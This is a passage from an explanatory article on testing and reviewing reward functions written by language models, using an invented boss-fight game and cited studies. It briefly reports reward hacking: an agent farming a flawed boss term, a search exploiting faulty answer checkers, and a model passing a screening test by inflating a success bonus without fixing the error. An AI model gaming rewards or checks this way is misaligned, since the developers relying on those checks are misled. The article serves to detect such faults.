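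A boss term that is always 0 passes all five tests because it never depends on the player, never falls as damage rises, doesn't change with scale and sums to zero. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order accepts a function that drops some of the elements. The boss-fight test should instead require that more damage always raises the reward, as it does under the designer's formula. This stricter rule also catches the wrong entity and integer division.

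None of the properties listed here determines the weights, so every property test would still pass if the code multiplied the boss term by 3 instead of 1. Hand-worked examples catch that mistake, which is a reason to use both kinds of test.

Some evidence supports combining them. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty solutions to short Python problems. Each kind detected 11 of the 16 faults, and together they detected 13. The sample is small, and the faulty programs were a benchmark's reference solutions rather than code written by a model.

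Coding agents can now find real bugs with property tests. Naziri and colleagues had an agent test ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports from the results. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3 by the time of the paper. In 78% of the tests, the agent checked a property stated in the documentation, which suggests that an agent testing reward code would benefit from a written formula.

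The study also found that behaviour is hard to test when a program doesn't show it. For instance, a test could check how the job scheduler cronie had read a line of its configuration only by pushing the program past one of its limits. Reward code that returns only a total has the same problem. The tests of the boss term above are simple because the function also returns a dictionary of the individual terms.

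### Checking the variables themselves

These tests all use constructed states, in which `boss_hp` is the boss's health by definition. In the real game, other code sets that value. If that code reads the player's health by mistake, the reward will be wrong even though every test above passes.

A developer can check the variables directly by comparing them with what the game displays. The developer can pause when the displayed numbers all differ, as in the unit tests, for example when the boss is at 320 and the player at 80, and print the values that the reward function receives. The developer can then let one blow land on the boss and see which variable changes. Some games animate their health bars or round the numbers, so the developer should wait until the display settles and allow for small differences.

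Including the unit in a variable's name also helps prevent unit errors. If Lu and colleagues had named their `boss_percentage` variable `boss_health_fraction`, a model would be less likely to divide it by 100.

Software can also check units. *SA4U* (2022) covers unit errors that an analysis can find without running the program. Ordinary units offer limited help with game health because the boss's and the player's health are both measured in hit points. Separate units for boss points and player points would expose a division of one by the other, but not the full wrong-entity error, because player points divided by player points give a plain number, as the correct calculation does. Robot code has a similar problem with positions measured in metres from different origins, and *PHYSFRAME* (2021) applies type checking to those frames of reference.

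Range assertions stop the program when a value leaves its possible range:

```python
assert 0 <= after.boss_hp <= after.boss_max
assert -1 <= terms["boss"] <= 1
```

The first line catches a percentage such as 75 where the maximum is 1, but it accepts a fraction such as 0.75 where the maximum is 100. The second line catches none of the seven errors on the worked transition, because all the faulty boss terms lie between −0.05 and 0.75.

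A limit on the running total is a stronger test. The boss starts each episode at full health, so the sum of the boss terms since the start must stay between 0 and 1. Reversed subtraction breaks this limit on the first hit. A wrong denominator breaks it once the boss has lost more than 100 health, and using a level instead of a change usually breaks it on the second step. A health value carried over from a damaged boss breaks it on the first step of the new episode. Code that reads the player's health instead of the boss's still passes, because the player's lost health also adds up to between 0 and 1. A few episodes with scripted or random actions are enough for this check, as long as some of the attacks hit.

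### Planting errors to test the tests

Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct if they would also pass on faulty code. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect errors. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one planted error, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

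*MIST-RL* (2026) lists standard changes such as replacing `+` with `-` or `<` with `<=`. Reward code also needs changes that match its typical errors, such as swapping `boss_` with `player_` or `before` with `after`, or leaving out the reset.

The tests can be compared on nine mutants of the boss-fight function: the seven errors, `<=` in place of `<` in the bonus, and `before.won` in place of `after.won`. The worked transition catches five. The transition with unequal fractions catches six if the test checks every term. The five property tests also catch six, and occasionally a seventh when the no-change test draws a boss health of exactly 200. The transition with unequal fractions catches all nine when combined with a reset test, a boundary test at 200 and a winning step.

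Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. If the boss's maximum health never changes, dividing by `before.boss_max` always gives the same result as dividing by `after.boss_max`. Someone has to recognise these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the score.

Mutation scores show that tests written by models miss many errors. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. The applications had an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant violated one requirement. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of its tests were valid, meaning they passed on the correct program. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four agents killed less than 40%.

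The agents seem to have understood the specifications, because programs they wrote from the same texts passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Giving them the working program as well didn't improve their scores. Many suites were too small or lacked the right combination of inputs. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths and the mutant ignored the second, so a test with one path missed the error that a test with two caught. The worked transition misses the wrong-entity error in much the same way.

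A short code change can be wrong in many ways. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes an eleven-line bug fix and eight variants that change its behaviour. A test that only checked that the original input no longer caused an error caught at most one of the eight.

Researchers have applied mutation testing to reinforcement learning, but mostly to parts other than the reward formula. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) defined 11 kinds of mutation in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, including wrong network settings and rewards in the wrong order. The mutation closest to an error in the reward formula adds random noise to the reward. They trained 20 agents for each combination of task, algorithm and mutation, and compared them with 20 agents trained without mutations.

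With noise on every step, the comparison detected the mutation in none, one or two of six combinations of task and algorithm, depending on the statistical criterion. This fits the earlier finding that training can average out random errors, so many of these agents probably learned about as well as healthy ones. When the mutation replaced the reward and the next state with unrelated values, every criterion detected it in all six combinations.

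Thomas and colleagues proposed 15 kinds of mutation based on their catalogue of real faults and implemented eight. Two of the others would have changed the reward, by making it sparse or changing its scale. They left out mutations that need custom code for each environment. Making a reward sparse, for example, requires knowing how that environment calculates it.

No published study seems to have planted errors in reward formulas and counted how many a set of unit tests finds. Such a study would need much less compute than either of these projects, because the tests call the reward function directly, without training an agent.

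### A fuzzing study of answer checkers

The closest published experiment tested checkers, the programs that reward language models for correct answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each checker. A fuzzer (a program that generates difficult inputs) then produced answers designed to expose typical mistakes. The experiment covered maths answers, tool calls (structured messages that tell another program what to do) and short Python functions.

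The faulty maths checker accepted the first number anywhere in the response. The faulty tool-call checker checked that the required fields were present but ignored their values. The faulty code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that printed the expected text without computing it. Ray ran both versions on the same cases with ten random seeds. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that a checker accepted.

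| Type of answer | Cases per seed | Incorrect cases | False-positive rate, faulty checker | False-positive rate, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

Ray also fixed the faults one at a time. For maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the error rate from 0.833 to 0.233. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, but comparing numbers more strictly removed the remaining errors. For tool calls, checking the values in each field helped most.

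The faults were easy to exploit. A search that picked answers from a fixed pool, using only the rewards as feedback, found an incorrect but rewarded answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls.

The strict checkers' perfect scores apply only to the generated cases, and Ray had planted the faults those cases were designed to expose. The tool-call and code sets contained no correct answers, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 0 on them. A smaller experiment included four correct programs, and the strict checker accepted all four. Ray didn't train a neural network on any of the rewards.

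A score of 0 can be misleading. In a test on existing software, the open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 incorrect tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so it never checked their contents. Similarly, if no generated state in a reward test brings the boss below half health, the half-health bonus passes without ever having run.

For a game, the equivalent experiment would compare the model's reward function with a simple version that a person wrote from the formula, using thousands of generated transitions. After an edit, a tester can compare the new code with the earlier version, using transitions from recorded play.

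### Tests built into reward-writing systems

Systems that generate reward functions usually test them before training, but mainly for crashes. LEARN-Opt, a system by Cardenoso and Caarls, checks that the code runs and that its output has the right shape and type. All seven faulty versions of the boss-fight function would pass these checks.

LEARN-Opt also has a step that could introduce a wrong variable. The simulator supplies the state as a list of numbers, and a language model uses a prose description to map each position to a variable. The model that writes the reward function and the one that writes the performance measures both receive this map. If the map had the player's health and the boss's mixed up, the reward and the measures would share the mistake. The built-in tests don't compare the map with the simulator.

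In *LARG²*, Perez and colleagues go further, first running the generated function on placeholder inputs and returning any error message to the model. They then ask the model for a functional test, which the prompt limits to whether the reward should be positive or negative and whether the success value should be 1 or 0.

On the worked transition, where the reward should be positive, a sign test would catch reversed subtraction and integer division but miss the other five errors. It would also miss integer division if the player took no damage, because the prompt allows 0 for a positive reward.

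The prompt includes the generated function but not an independently calculated answer, so the model can copy the function's mistakes into the test. The sample test that Perez and colleagues print also departs from the instructions. It requires exact rewards such as −0.4871, with no explanation of where they came from. The expected reward is 0 for cubes at the target and 0.15 for cubes only close to it. The test also sets the target's height at 0.15 metres, although the prompt places the robot's base, which stands on the table, at 0.78 metres. The function under test isn't printed, so it is unclear whether the mistake is in the function, the test or both.

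*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates reward functions for the racing game. The system calls each function on randomly sampled states and actions, and asks the model to rewrite it if it crashes. At this stage, the system checks only that the function runs. Developers could use the same random states for property tests, and would only have to add the rules that the reward must satisfy.

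## Can a reward function be checked against recorded play?

A reward function needs only transitions as input, so a developer can run it on saved play and add up the rewards for each recording without training anything. The recordings might come from human players, scripted characters or earlier training runs. If someone who has watched them thinks one went better than another, but it has a lower total reward, there is a fault in the code or in the objective behind it.

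### Comparing returns with a person's ranking

Suppose a developer has three recordings of the boss fight (the game and the recordings are both invented). The returns are undiscounted. Each sum lists the boss, player and distance terms, then any bonuses the player earned for half health and winning.

| Recording | What happens | Correct code | Wrong-entity code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | The player covers the level and wins, losing 40 health | 1 − 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.0 | 0.4 − 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.4 |
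| Death | The boss loses 10% of its health, and the player dies 90% of the way along | 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Survival | Damage and progress are the same, but the player loses only 20 health and time runs out | 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |

Both versions rank the win above the loss, so a test that only checks that ranking would pass the faulty code. Adding more wins and losses wouldn't help, because under the faulty code a win that covers the whole level always returns at least 2.2 and a loss never returns more than 1.7.

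Comparing the death with the survival exposes the error, because a person would prefer the survival but the faulty code gives it 1.0 and the death 1.4. The two recordings match in boss damage and progress, so differences in those bonuses can't mask how the code scores the player's health. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest building such pairs deliberately. When a trained agent does something undesirable, they take the recorded trajectory, change it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compare the two returns.

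They also tested nine published reward functions for self-driving cars with a single comparison, between the return of a drive that crashes halfway and that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. People designed these rewards, and the faults seem to lie in the objectives rather than the arithmetic. A wrong ranking doesn't show whether the objective or the arithmetic is at fault, so someone still has to read the code.

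Catching different errors requires comparing different pairs of recordings. The next table adds a fourth recording, in which the player again survives with the same progress and health but removes 40% of the boss's health instead of 10%.

| Code | Win | Survival, 40% damage | Survival, 10% damage | Death | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | right |
| Wrong entity | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | wrong |
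| Reversed subtraction | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | wrong |
| Integer division | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | tie |
| Wrong denominator | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | right |
| Inverted comparison | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | right |

Without the fourth recording, only the wrong-entity code would get the order wrong. A useful set of recordings therefore has at least one matched pair for each term of the reward.

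A wrong denominator leaves the order intact because it changes only the sizes of the returns. Knox and colleagues have a test for that too, based on a gamble. Suppose the player can settle for the survival with 10% damage or take a risk that ends in either the win or the death. The two choices have equal expected returns when the chance of winning is

p = (survival − death) / (win − death)

With the correct code, p is 0.4/2.5, or 16%. With the wrong denominator it is 0.4/5.2, or about 8%, so an agent would take the gamble with only half the chance of winning. With the wrong-entity code, an agent would choose certain death over survival. Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine driving rewards. Under all nine, an agent would drive rather than stay parked even at a crash rate higher than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk teenager.

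### Comparing the code before and after an edit

When a model edits an existing reward function, the old version provides a ready-made comparison. The developer runs both versions on the same recorded transitions and lists every term that changed:

```python
def changed_terms(episodes, old, new):
    changes = []
    for e, episode in enumerate(episodes):
        old_memory = {"half_paid": False}
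        new_memory = {"half_paid": False}
        for t, (before, after) in enumerate(episode):
            _, was = old(before, after, old_memory)
            _, now = new(before, after, new_memory)
            for name in sorted(was.keys() | now.keys()):
                a, b = was.get(name, 0), now.get(name, 0)
                if abs(a - b) > 1e-9:
                    changes.append((e, t, name, a, b))
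    return changes
```

Each version keeps its own state and processes the steps in their original order, because the half-health bonus depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The function compares individual terms rather than totals, so it still detects two changes that cancel out in the total.

Suppose the designer asks a model to raise the half-health bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 and change nothing else. There are 40 recordings, and the boss falls below half health in 25 of them. The list should have exactly 25 entries, all in the `half` term and all going from 0.2 to 0.3. In this invented case, the model has also tidied the boss term by wrapping it in `max(0, ...)`, and the list contains two kinds of entry:

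| Recorded step | Term | Old | New | Did the request call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss falls from 204 to 196 | `half` | 0.2 | 0.3 | yes |
| Boss heals from 300 to 320 | `boss` | −0.05 | 0 | no |

The reviewer doesn't need to work out what `max` does to see that a request about a bonus shouldn't affect steps on which the boss heals. If the list had only 20 `half` entries, that would also be a fault, because five fights that should earn the larger bonus would still get the old one.

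Comparing only the returns can miss a change. If an edit gives the bonus when the boss's health reaches 40% instead of 50%, every recording in which it drops below 40% keeps the same return. The list would show the bonus disappearing from one step and appearing on a later one.

This method finds only differences between the two versions, so it misses any error they share. It also misses differences that appear only in situations the recordings lack. For example, if the boss never heals in any of the 40 recordings, the tidied boss term looks harmless.

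### Screening generated rewards before training

CARD, the system that Sun and colleagues built, uses recorded play to decide whether a revised reward function is worth training on. The method, trajectory preference evaluation, works as follows:

1. The system trains a policy on the model's first reward function, without any screening, and saves 100 trajectories marked as successes or failures.
2. The model revises the function after reading how the training went.
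3. The system runs the new function on the saved trajectories and divides each return by the number of steps.
4. It calculates how often a success has a higher average than a failure.
5. If the share exceeds 0.8, the system trains a new policy and saves more trajectories. Otherwise it skips training and sends the model the share, with the step-by-step rewards of one success and one failure.

The formal definition is stricter and requires the lowest-scoring success to beat the highest-scoring failure. The 0.8 threshold tolerates some mistakes in the order.

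Policies trained with CARD's rewards roughly matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards on ten of 12 simulated robot tasks, and did clearly better on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for *Eureka*. When Sun and colleagues removed one kind of feedback at a time on three tasks, performance fell without the preference feedback. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how many faulty reward functions the screening stopped or how many good ones it rejected.

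One printed example suggests that the screening can go wrong. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, a successful run of 104 steps had a return of −170.08 and a failed run of 200 steps had a return of −33.37. The model halved the penalties for distance and movement, multiplied the lifting reward by five and left the grasping reward unchanged. The successful run's return became −85.04, half the earlier figure to the last printed digit. That is possible only if the lifting and grasping rewards were both zero throughout a run that had supposedly lifted the cube.

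Sun and colleagues don't comment on this. The reward code reads the cube's position from the simulator, so a replay gives the correct rewards only if the software first restores each recorded state. If it didn't, that would explain the numbers, and so would a wrong success label. The function that failed this comparison is also the one they print as CARD's finished reward for the task. CARD matched or beat the other reward-writing methods on every task, so the screening may have rejected a usable function.

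Dividing by the number of steps can make correct code fail the test. Sun and colleagues do it because in many robot tasks a success ends the episode early, which gives failures more time to collect reward. But in the boss fight, death also ends the episode early. Suppose the win takes 600 steps and the death only 90. The correct code then averages 0.0050 per step for the win and 0.0056 for the death, so the death scores higher.

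Comparing average reward per step can also miss an error. Suppose the code adds a stray 0.01 at every step, and another recording shows a player who walks the level unhurt, never attacks and runs out of time after 2,000 steps. That player's return is 1 + 20 = 21, compared with 3 + 6 = 9 for the win, so training would favour avoiding the fight. But the win has the higher average, 0.015 compared with 0.0105, so a developer should compare total returns as well.

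A model can also pass this kind of test without fixing the fault. In a door-unlocking task, after receiving preference feedback, the model added a large reward for success, which sharply raised the success rate. But a large enough success reward ranks every success above every failure regardless of what the other terms compute, just as the win bonus does in the wrong-entity code.

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, adapted the idea to settings where no training is possible between revisions. Their system needs one expert trajectory and a set of unlabelled recordings. It also makes noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding small random errors to every observation and action except those in the last transition. Each candidate function then gets a dominance score:

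S = ½ × (share of recordings with returns no higher than λ + share of noisy copies with returns below λ)

Here λ is the expert's return, adjusted by a small tolerance. If the expert trajectory were the boss-fight win with 40 health lost and all the other recordings were losses, the wrong-entity code would get the maximum on the first half of the score.

### Measuring agreement with a person

*PROF* and CARD compare good play with bad play. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's full ranking instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient looks at every pair of trajectories that the person has ranked:

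σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person ranked in the same order as the returns, and Q is the number ranked in the opposite order. X is the number of pairs with equal returns in which the person ranked one higher, and Y is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considered equal. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

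Suppose the person ranks the four boss-fight recordings as the correct code does. The wrong-entity code then has three pairs in the right order, two reversed and one tied, so σ = (3 − 2)/√(6 × 5), or about 0.18. The coefficient is 0.67 for reversed subtraction, 0.91 for integer division, and 1 for both the wrong denominator and the inverted comparison. The integer-division code gets 0.91 even though it never rewards a hit on the boss. The list of pairs on which the code and the person disagree is more useful for finding errors than the coefficient.

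The coefficient does not depend on how far apart the returns are, so multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change it. In tasks that never end, adding potential-based shaping does not change it either, as long as the trajectories compared start from the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for the grid world with food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. Ranking trajectories by hand is slow, but in this small grid world, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

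In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked another 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight reward terms for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with those weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Both studies also assumed the calculations inside the reward terms were correct, so they don't show whether the coefficient helps people find calculation errors.

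### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If a correct reward function is available, a developer can measure how far another one is from it. The simplest way is to correlate the two sets of returns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn a correlation ρ into a distance between 0 and 1:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Across the win, the death and the survival, the correct and wrong-entity returns have a correlation of 0.91 and a distance of 0.21. The correlation is high even though the death and the survival swap order, because the win's return is far higher than either of theirs.

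Gleave and colleagues use this episode-level measure only as a baseline. Their own measure, EPIC, compares rewards on single transitions after removing any potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E stands for the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If the reward contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added averages cancel it. EPIC then applies the distance formula to the adjusted rewards, so shaping, positive scaling and adding a constant to every reward don't change the distance.

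EPIC ignores shaping, which is a serious drawback for the boss fight. Without discounting, the boss term and the wrong-entity term both have the form of potential-based shaping. EPIC removes both, so the distance between the correct and faulty code is 0. The two versions still have different best policies, because their potentials aren't always zero when an episode ends.

With γ at 0.99, EPIC no longer removes the terms completely, but what remains differs by at most 0.01 per step. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by training on the wrong function is at most

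16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the correct rewards and K is smaller when the sampled transitions cover those that the two best policies would produce. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the limit by 100, so even a small distance allows for a large loss.

Later measures address other weaknesses. EPIC calls the reward function on pairs of unrelated states, including jumps that could never happen in play. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards can be inaccurate there. Its measure, DARD, draws only next states that the environment could produce:

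C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ follows from s, and S″ follows from s′. Like EPIC, DARD ignores shaping and scale.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that both measures become unreliable when recordings cover few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative, SRRD, adds further averages to compensate for missing transitions. Poor coverage is less of a problem for reward code than for stored reward values, because a developer can call the code on any pair of states.

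STARC, a family of measures from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, has the strongest guarantee. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two functions put all policies in the same order. One version adjusts the reward with

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as random play. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the difference. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the return lost, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

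The drawback is that someone has to estimate V, which can be difficult in a large game. The distance estimates are also rough. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, though still well below the 1.71 between opposite rewards.

All these distances need a correct function for comparison. A developer who has one can subtract the two functions' outputs on every transition, which finds calculation errors more directly. The distances are more useful when the new version is supposed to return different numbers, for example after a model has rescaled every term.

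### Play that the recordings don't contain

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function to show how recorded play can mislead. In a maze, it matched the correct reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. On recordings of an expert, its EPIC distance from the correct reward (multiplied by 1,000 for readability) was 0.05, the same as the correct reward's distance from itself. The distance was 17 on random play and 397 on a mixture of the two, which went round the maze's wall and also strayed from the goal. An agent trained on this reward had a return of about −30 under the correct reward, compared with −5 for one trained on the correct reward.

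Rewards can fail this way without anyone designing them to. In the same maze, Gleave and colleagues tested two reward functions, each learned alongside a policy. Those policies had returns of about −5, but new policies trained from scratch on the same reward functions had returns of −27 and −31, probably because they reached transitions where the rewards were wrong.

The boss-fight code with `max(0, ...)` has the same weakness. If the boss heals 20 health twice in a recording, the error adds 0.1 to the return. The returns of the four recordings differ by at least 0.3, so their order stays correct. But a trained agent that lets the boss heal 20 health and then removes it again, 60 times over, collects an extra 3.0, as much as the entire winning episode.

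Varied recordings reduce this risk. Muslimani and colleagues collected theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used policies saved at various stages of training. For a game, a developer can add scripted attempts to exploit the reward, such as standing still, walking back and forth, or waiting for the boss to heal. CARD adds new trajectories after each training run, so it checks later revisions against whatever earlier agents discovered. The recordings will still lack any exploit that no earlier agent or script has tried.

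## Can a person or another model find the error by reading the code?

A reader can catch an error that doesn't show up in recorded play, for example by asking what `max(0, ...)` does to the boss term when the boss heals. But a faulty line often looks right because its variable names match what the reader expects to find.

### Tracing each variable to its definition

To avoid relying on names, a reviewer can look up the definition of every value in a reward term and write down its owner (the player or the boss, for example), unit, range, direction (what makes it rise or fall) and when the code reads it. The reviewer then works out the same facts for the result and compares them with the designer's formula.

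Here is an invented faulty line for the boss-fight reward, with the definitions it depends on:

```python
# reward.py
boss_lost = (before.target_hp - after.target_hp) / after.target_max

# state.py
target = characters[boss.target_id]
target_hp = target.hp
target_max = target.max_hp
```

`target` is defined as the character the boss is attacking, which is the player, but in the reward file it looks like the character the player is attacking.

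| Value | Owner | Unit | Range | Direction | When read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `before.target_hp` | player | hit points | 0 to 100 | falls when the player is hit | before the step |
| `after.target_hp` | player | hit points | 0 to 100 | falls when the player is hit | after the step |
| `after.target_max` | player | hit points | 100 | fixed | after the step |
| Result of the line | player | fraction | −1 to 1 | rises when the player is hit | change over the step |
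| Designer's formula | boss | fraction | −1 to 1 | rises when the boss is hit | change over the step |

The last two rows have different owners, so this is the same as the wrong-entity error. The result's unit, range and timing all match the formula, which is why someone reading the line quickly would miss the error.

The other errors show up in other columns. A reversed subtraction makes the result fall when the boss is hit. Code that uses the health level instead of the change in health takes only one reading, but calculating a loss requires two. A saved value that survives a reset has the wrong time of reading, because it may come from the previous episode. Integer division restricts the range of the result to whole numbers, when it should include fractions.

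The same method would expose the errors in several of the real cases described earlier. Wang and colleagues found generated functions that used direction numbers as action numbers, which contradicts how those values are defined. In the robot-hand function from *Text2Touch*, the model treated a limit as an angle, although the value being limited has no unit.

The correct boss-fight function reads 11 different values, so a person could fill in the table by hand. For the robot hand, which has more than 70 variables, a model could draft the table and a person could check it against the source code. The model should work from the code rather than from a prose description, which is all the model had in Cardenoso and Caarls's system. There seems to be no published measurement of how many errors people or models find this way.

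### Two critics for reward code

In *Auto MC-Reward*, GPT-4 both writes the reward function and reviews it. The writer must begin with comments that explain its plan. The reviewer looks for syntax errors and checks whether the code matches the comments, meets the requirements for reward functions and takes account of the game information in the prompt, such as block names and units. If the function fails, the writer revises and resubmits it, for up to three reviews. According to the published pseudocode, a function that fails the third review gets one more revision and then goes into training without another check.

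The researchers measured how much the critic helped on the task of finding diamonds, with and without the model that studies failed episodes.

| Models used | Success rate | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writer only | 35.1% | 58.2% |
| Writer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% |
| Writer and failure analysis | 43.1% | 47.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% |

The critic improved the agent's game performance by 5.4 percentage points without failure analysis and by 2.1 points with it. These figures don't measure how many errors the critic found. The table also doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the 2.1-point gain could be due to chance.

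The critic also missed the swapped weights and the wrong distance in one draft. If the published cow function went through the usual review, the critic missed the mismatch between the comment about injury and the health test, although it is instructed to compare code with comments. Comments, like tests, can repeat the writer's misreading of the request.

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a critic on a sign error. The system, ERFSL, writes reward code for simulated mobile agents that must collect data in time, save energy, and avoid collisions and borders. GPT-4o writes a separate reward term for each requirement. The system tests each term on its own, then prompts the model to read the training log and answer yes or no to whether the agent met the requirement. If the answer is no, the critic lists possible causes, rereads the environment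 code and the requirement, and writes a corrected term. The researchers report that one round of feedback was enough for every term, with both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

They then planted an error by changing `reward -= ...` to `reward += ...` in the collision term, so that the agent earned reward for colliding. The critic found and corrected the reversed sign. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o the complete reward function and the training figures, in a prompt modelled on *Eureka*. GPT-4o changed only the weights, even when the prompt included the sentence "This code contains errors." No positive weight can repair this mistake, because raising it makes collisions more rewarding and lowering it only makes the wrong reward smaller.

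This result comes from one planted error in one task, and the paper doesn't report how often the researchers repeated the test. They gave the critic a single term to read, required it to assume that the term had failed, and gave it a step-by-step procedure, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. It also can't show whether the critic would report an error in a correct term, because the critic was always told to assume a failure. No one seems to have published a repeat with a model from 2025 or 2026, and a current model might well find the reversed sign in the complete function.

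### Auditors for optimisation programs

Larger tests exist for a related kind of code, programs for optimisation solvers. Companies use these solvers to find, for example, the cheapest delivery plan, and language models can turn a written problem into a program for one. These programs can have reversed signs in the objective, wrong indices or wrong parameters, and still run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *OptArgus* that, for some models, up to 31.1% of the programs that returned the right optimal value still misrepresented the problem in some way.

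*OptArgus* is also the name of their auditing system. It first lists the objects, quantities, index sets, requirements and units in the problem description, much like the variable table above. A coordinating model then sends the program to specialists for the objective, the decision variables, the constraints and the solver code. A final stage merges their findings and drops the weakly supported ones. The researchers compared this system with a single call to the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, given the same list of 83 error types.

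| Test | Single call | *OptArgus* |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 484 correct programs | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| First finding in the right category, 1,266 planted errors | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| First finding names the exact error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 for detecting any error, 6,292 real model outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| F1 for errors in the objective, same outputs | 0.404 | 0.541 |

*OptArgus* improves most on the single call by raising fewer false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 programs are faulty and both auditors flag all ten. At these rates, the single call would also flag about 47 correct programs, and *OptArgus* about 13. Fewer than one in five of the single call's warnings would be correct, compared with more than two in five for *OptArgus*. The objective is the part of these programs most like a reward function, but only 92 of the real outputs had an error in it.

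*SemOPT* found that silent errors were harder to repair than crashes. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, a model corrected 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or had no feasible solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and misrepresented the problem. The benchmark appears to have only 42 problems, so both rates come from small numbers of programs.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of correct and faulty programs that all ran. They measured how often it scored a correct program above a faulty one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On three sets of problems, the trained model was right 74%, 82% and 83% of the time. Without the training, the same model was right 55% to 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Nano was right 60% to 70% of the time. Both are small models, so stronger ones would probably need less training. There is no comparable collection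 of correct and faulty reward functions to train on, but developers could make one by adding errors to correct functions.

### False alarms and wrong diagnoses

Ordinary code review by language models also produces many false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models couldn't run the code. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the faulty solutions but rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version, it rejected 87.9% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less with the longer prompt. On another set of tasks, its rejections of correct code rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while its acceptance of faulty code fell from 2.4% to 0.6%.

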